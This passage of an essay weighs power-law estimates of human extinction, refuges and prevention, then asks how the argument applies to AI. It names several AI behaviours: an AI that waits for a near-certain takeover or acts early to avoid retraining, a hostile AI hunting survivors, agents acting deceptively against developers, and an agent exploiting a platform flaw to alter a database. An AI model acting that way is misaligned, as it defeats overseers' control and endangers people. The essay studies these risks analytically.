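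The multiplication works only if the groups fail independently, and Rodriguez says that any link between their fates would make extinction more likely than she estimates. If there were a 5 percent chance that something would kill every group, such as a persistent disease or a much longer winter than expected, the risk of extinction would be at least 5 percent however many groups there were. She also leaves out the possibility of a second catastrophe, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think combinations of disasters are a more plausible route to extinction than most single ones. Her estimates are also preliminary, as she spent between one and three hours on most of the questions and no more than ten on any.

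She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. This is less pessimistic than it looks next to Hanson's threshold of 100, because she counts people before the collapse and he counts them after it. If one in fifty survives the collapse, his 100 people correspond to 5,000 just after the disaster, close to the lower end of her range. Her 800,000 would shrink to 16,000, still far above his threshold. Her work therefore fits the soft cutoff well and gives a reason to think that collapse alone would rarely turn a catastrophe into an extinction.

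### Which disasters would a refuge decide?

A refuge is decisive only if the people inside survive and those outside either die or cannot recover without them. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, reviewed the catastrophes other researchers had proposed and found few that met these conditions. Some, such as an attack by hostile AI, would kill people in refuges too. Earthquakes and hurricanes would leave too many survivors for a refuge to matter. An earthquake cannot be much larger than the one in Chile in 1960, because rock breaks before it can store enough strain.

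The world also already has accidental refuges. Nuclear submarines carry crews of more than 100 and can stay underwater for over 90 days. Switzerland has bunker space for its whole population, and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern infrastructure. Beckstead could think of only two disasters that might leave a refuge's residents as the sole survivors, and he doubted that either would. One was a pandemic designed to kill everyone. The other was the use of bombs designed to spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt, though nobody is known to have built one.

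After a famine or a social collapse, a refuge would hold a tiny fraction of the world's remaining food and skills. Its advantage would be having food and tools in one place with trained people who could cooperate while other survivors were scattered. Beckstead thought this was the most promising use of refuges, but guessed that money would do more good if spent on ordinary biosecurity, nuclear security or plans for producing food after a disaster.

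Since then, biologists have described a threat that fits his narrow category better. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known life, and immune systems might fail to stop them. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them. *The four pillars*, a proposal for surviving engineered plagues, describes a worst case in which such an organism infects people, animals and plants, persists in soil or dust, and spreads worldwide within months. Hanson's hunter-gatherers would then have little protection even in a remote forest, and no safe place to hunt.

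A refuge against such an organism might have to operate for years without relying on the surface. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra make this independence a central requirement and discuss how people underground or in space could grow food and deal with waste. *The four pillars* instead proposes protecting many people where they already live. If everyone wore masks that cut particles a hundredfold both when breathing in and when breathing out, transmission between them would fall 10,000-fold. They would still need plenty of clean rooms for eating and sleeping.

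### Islands, and the case for prevention

A large island could protect millions of people, enough to keep some industry going. Jehn and colleagues report that during the Covid-19 pandemic, island nations had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with about 194 in other countries. The sea also reduces the cooling after a nuclear war or a large eruption, and the Southern Hemisphere has no nuclear-armed states.

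Their review of 152 documents found no place resilient to every kind of global catastrophe. Australia did best across the widest range, but it depends on trade, and its alliance with the United States could make it a target. New Zealand grows plenty of food but has active volcanoes and little industry. They counted a country's strengths even if only one document mentioned them, so their comparison is more a list of candidates than a ranking. Islands also have a weakness that Rodriguez's calculation leaves out. If most survivors live in one region, a single disaster can reach them all.

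Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a way to compare refuges with other precautions. They write the probability of extinction from a given risk as

p = c · g · e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone. Prevention lowers c, response lowers g and resilience lowers e. Halving any of them halves p, so they advise asking which is easiest to halve. With a large budget they would spend on all three, since the cheapest improvements to each run out.

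Refuges lower only e, and Hanson's two cutoffs imply different values of e. A war that would kill everyone under the hard cutoff has only a 1 in 1,600 chance of leaving fewer than 100 survivors under the soft one. Refuges therefore seem more useful under the soft cutoff, which also makes extinction less likely.

Suppose refuges reduced the number of survivors needed from 1,000 to 10. Under the soft cutoff, the yearly chance of extinction through war would fall from about 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 4.1 million, a reduction of about 1.4 in a million. Making wars of every size 1 percent rarer would reduce the chance by 10 in a million under the hard cutoff, but by almost nothing under the soft one. If the two cost the same and refuges do nothing under a hard cutoff, making wars rarer lowers the expected risk more for anyone who thinks the hard cutoff has more than about a 12 percent chance of being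 right. It would also save lives in the far more common wars that are much too small to threaten extinction.

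## Does the argument carry over to artificial intelligence?

Hanson's chapter does not discuss artificial intelligence. The book covers it in a separate chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has argued with Hanson about the subject for years. Anyone who applies the power law to AI is extending Hanson's argument to a hazard that has no record of mass deaths, so there is no data to fit a curve to.

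### Hanson's later writing on AI

Hanson's own writing on AI is mostly about the sizes of innovations. Yudkowsky fears "foom", in which one AI system improves itself so quickly that nobody can control it. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson argues that one system could pull far ahead only through an unusually large advance, and that most of the value of innovation comes from many small ones. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. Hanson answered that one big advance should change our estimate of how the sizes of advances are distributed no more than 9/11 changed our estimate for terrorist attacks, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

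Hanson returns to the chapter's question of whether the few largest events or the many smaller ones add up to more, and for innovations he reaches the opposite answer. He argues that they are more like tornadoes than wars, since huge ones happen but the small ones add up to more. He measures their size by citations, which follow nearly the same curve in most fields, and the curve appears lognormal. A commenter replied with the example of the atomic bomb, which shows that research can move in small steps while its effects arrive all at once. Many small advances each left the largest possible nuclear explosion at zero, until together they produced one of 22 kilotons.

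The size of the steps also affects how much warning people get. Hanson says in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that if AI came in a single leap, expected on average in 200 years, it would have a 1 in 200 chance of arriving each year, and it would make sense to prepare immediately. If it came in small steps, people would see problems before it was too late. At the time, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. That now looks far too long, because Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that speed, people would have little time to react even if AI came in small steps.

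Hanson comes closest to the chapter's reasoning in *Foom Liability* (2023). Foom needs many things to go wrong together, including a huge secret innovation, a radical change in the AI's values and owners who notice nothing. He therefore expects many near misses for every full disaster, and proposes making owners pay for them:

D = (M + H) · F^N

D is the damages owed, H is the harm to victims, and N is the number of danger signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The signs include deception, self-improvement and theft. Lawmakers would choose the constants M and F. If F is 2, an owner pays 64 times as much for harm involving six of the signs as for the same harm involving none. The Institute for Law & AI also argues for punitive damages in near-miss cases, because nobody could enforce a judgment after a catastrophe.

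This is similar to Hanson's advice to prevent large wars and plagues by stopping small ones. It assumes that small events are more common than large ones, but their sizes don't have to follow a power law. It works only if near misses happen, and a long list of conditions for foom doesn't guarantee that they will. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson calls sudden large advances and broadly useful technologies "each quite rare". A reader objected that the two go together, because an AI that could improve itself would also advance quickly. If the conditions for foom tend to occur together, cases that meet only some of them may be rare.

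### Base rates from past catastrophes

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, looked at past catastrophes of every kind and counted 11 since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade. That is a yearly chance of about 2 percent. All 11 were epidemics, wars or famines. He puts the yearly chance of an event that kills 10 percent of humanity at 0.2 percent. In Hanson's notation this is an α of 1, since events ten times as deadly are a tenth as likely.

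One more tenfold step, which Steinhardt does not take, would give a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an event that kills everyone. There is little evidence for that number, because the 0.2 percent annual rate it starts from amounts to about one event since 1500. The curve also seems to bend, since the rate falls only fourfold between events that kill 0.1 percent of humanity and events that kill 1 percent. Steinhardt suggests that the true curve may be lognormal, or that small catastrophes are missing from the records. If it is lognormal, the rate would fall more than tenfold in the last step. The calculation also assumes a hard cutoff.

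Steinhardt uses the historical base rate to estimate a 5 percent chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years, then separately adds 10 percentage points for AI as a personal judgement. Past causes of catastrophe either began on a global scale or could reach it by copying themselves or coordinating. AI systems can copy themselves and adapt quickly to new data. Developers can train them to coordinate, and they may seek power. But he also notes that no new technology has yet caused a catastrophe by his definition, which should lower the estimate.

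*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects such comparisons because no class of past events, including accidents with mass deaths, is similar enough to extinction by AI. This is a good objection to estimating the risk from AI using the rate of past disasters, but a weaker one to using history to learn what makes a hazard spread.

### A 239 percent chance

In 2024 a donor explaining his choice of charities guessed that superintelligent AI had a 20 percent chance of arriving within ten years and a 30 percent chance of causing human extinction if it did. Vasco Grilo, whose estimates of extinction through war were extremely low, multiplied the two to get a 6 percent chance of extinction within the decade. Using 1.60, the average exponent from studies of war deaths, he then calculated that a disaster has a 0.1^1.60, or 2.5 percent, chance of becoming ten times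 as large. At that rate, a 6 percent chance of extinction would imply a 239 percent chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity, which is impossible.

But 1.60 is a density exponent. The chance of *exceeding* a given size falls with α, which is 0.60, and 0.1^0.60 is 25 percent. The implied chance of losing a tenth of humanity is therefore 24 percent, which is high but possible. Braumoeller's war estimates, which Grilo quotes in *Can a war cause human extinction*, confirm the correction. They make a war with 8 billion deaths 17 times less likely than one with twice the deaths of the Second World War, while an exponent of 1.60 would make it more than 6,000 times less likely.

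The donor didn't notice the mistake, but he rejected the curve. He expected a superintelligent AI to kill either everyone or no one, and put the chance of an AI disaster that kills about a tenth of humanity within ten years at roughly 1 in 1,000. One of the few ways he could imagine it happening was a country giving an AI control of its nuclear weapons. By his numbers, an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity has about a 98 percent chance of killing everyone, compared with 25 percent under the power law. On a similar question, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median 50 percent chance that an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity would kill at least 95 percent. The middle half of their answers ran from 15 to 87.5 percent.

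Grilo put the chance of human extinction from any cause over the same ten years below one in a million. The donor rightly replied that even for someone 99 percent sure of the power law, most of the extinction risk would come from other models. A 1 percent chance that his own 6 percent estimate is correct gives a risk of 0.06 percent, at least 600 times Grilo's figure. Grilo answered that real tails usually fall faster than a power law, so the power law probably overstates the risk of extinction. That is a reason to lower the power law's estimate, but it doesn't remove the risk from the other models. The donor's argument doesn't support the 6 percent itself, which came from guesses he called off-the-cuff.

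### One distribution or two?

*The curve of AI death* proposes a power law, perhaps a "spikier" one, as the starting point for estimating deaths from AI. People use many AI systems of differing ability for many purposes, so we would expect many small failures, fewer large ones and very few enormous ones. On this view, every year without a medium-sized AI disaster is some evidence against a huge one.

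A commenter on Hanson's liability proposal explained why people who fear foom expect otherwise. An AI capable of taking over would realise that waiting would improve its chances, so it would not act with a 50 percent chance of success if it could soon have a 99.99 percent chance. Years without a disaster would then be weak evidence of safety.

This argument depends on the AI being able to wait. An AI might act early if it expected its developers to replace or retrain it soon, or if it overestimated its abilities. If many different systems had the opportunity, some would probably try too soon and fail. The case for a separate kind of event is therefore strongest if a single system gains abilities much faster than the rest, which Hanson doubts.

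Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a mathematical model of such an event. A quantity u, which might stand for computing power or an AI's degree of independence, varies at random. The loss Y depends on whether u reaches a threshold u_c:

Y = 0 if u < u_c

Y = g(x) if u ≥ u_c

Here x measures how far the system has moved from its safe state, and g converts that into a loss. Suppose u has a 1 percent chance of reaching the threshold, and everyone dies if it does. Then the chances of at least a thousand deaths, at least a million deaths, and extinction are all 1 percent. In Hanson's terms, α is zero over that whole range, and there would be no smaller disasters from which to estimate the chance of extinction.

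Perrier also derives a power-law tail, but from a different assumption, that the loss grows gradually as u moves further past the threshold. The loss then follows a power law only if u itself has a heavy enough tail. This conflicts with the paper's main theorem, which assumes that the extra distance needed for a larger loss shrinks towards zero. The model uses no data, so it shows only that a separate kind of event is possible. Perrier recommends monitoring u and keeping it well below the threshold, but it is still unclear what u would be in a real AI system.

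### Survivors and an adversary

Under Hanson's soft cutoff, some people survive a terrible disaster because they live far away or have supplies. A hostile AI, unlike an earthquake, might search for these survivors. If it did, remote farms and sealed mines would only delay their deaths. People would either stop the AI while many were still alive or all be killed, and this pattern is close to the hard cutoff. Refuges would be almost useless, and the only way to lower the risk would be to prevent such an AI or stop it early.

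Steinhardt's review of animal extinctions helps show when this would apply. Most predators do not wipe out their prey, because they starve as the prey becomes rare. Humans had other food, so they could wipe out many large mammals. Similarly, an AI that could run its own power stations and factories would not need people. But an AI that relied on human workers would lose its electricity as society collapsed, so the collapse Hanson fears might save the survivors.

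Refuges could help more in other AI disasters. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, the number of people who survived the epidemic would depend on how it spread and how much people's resistance varied. An AI could also take power without killing many people, and a power law for deaths would not count such a takeover. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff compared advanced AI with precedents such as new species and past inventions. His average estimates of the chance that it causes human extinction by 2070 range from about 0.03 to 4 percent, but on average he expects it to control between 16 and 26 percent of the resources humans now control.

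### Incidents and losses so far

Freitas-Groff also fitted curves to deaths in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. A power law put the annual chance of AI killing 8 billion people between 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 22,000. Normal and lognormal curves put it at zero. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and the database held at most a few dozen incidents in which people died. He concluded that these data provide little evidence about extinction.

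A much larger collection doesn't solve this problem. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and found a power law with an exponent of 2.53. But it measured each incident's size by the number of reports about it, so the exponent describes news coverage, not harm. A false rumour about a celebrity could outrank a fatal accident. The rule for grouping reports also affects the tail. A looser rule put more than 260,000 reports into one "incident". Under the stricter rule, the largest incident has 151 reports. Each of the program's two searches kept only the 150 closest matches for any report, so this limit may have cut the tail short.

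Insurers have better data on cyberattacks and software failures, harms that AI could increase. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 events with several victims each. The number of victims per event fits a density exponent of 1.74, or an α of 0.74, so events at least ten times as large are about 5.5 times rarer. (One equation in the paper uses 1.74 instead of 0.74, the same mistake that produced the 239 percent, but the answer is correct.) The largest events would therefore dominate expected losses, as they do for wars, although a lognormal distribution fits about as well.

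Extrapolating from their data, Henderson and colleagues expect a loss of $200 billion about once every 206 years. That loss would be 100 times their value for the largest event in the data, the attack on users of the file-transfer program MOVEit. Even for events only ten times the size of MOVEit, the forecast depends heavily on which years are counted and how much MOVEit cost. Their curve predicts one such event about every 28 years, but a separate list has nine between 1998 and 2026 if MOVEit cost $1 billion. They point out that most of the losses on that list came before 2005, and that only one event since then qualifies if MOVEit cost $1.7 billion.

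AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have an even shorter record. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but that use grew so much faster that incidents per use fell by about 80 percent. Meanwhile, the worst cases became more serious, going from a chatbot that invented a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. Trout and colleagues see signs of "thickening tails", meaning that extreme losses are becoming relatively more common.

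The worst cases could have grown without any change in the distribution, because incidents quadrupled over those two years and more incidents give more chances of a large loss. If losses followed a power law with an α of 0.74, that increase alone would make the typical largest loss about 6.5 times as big. A better reason for concern in the report is that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one fault could harm many businesses at once. The report also says that past losses quickly become a poor guide to future ones as AI abilities change, and predicts that ordinary private insurance would cover almost none of the losses from societal disasters above $50 billion.

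Incidents that kill nobody can still be informative. Trout and colleagues note that AI agents have sometimes acted deceptively or caused harm against their developers' wishes. They also describe an agent that exploited a flaw in the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey and, within two hours, could read and change the platform's database.

A power law fitted to deaths would leave out any such incident in which nobody died. But investigators could track how often agents act against their developers' wishes, how quickly anyone notices and how many of Hanson's danger signs are present. That would help them estimate the chance that people lose control of a more capable system, though not how many would die if they did. A rise in such incidents per use would be a warning, but a fall could mean either that the systems had become safer or that they had become better at avoiding detection.
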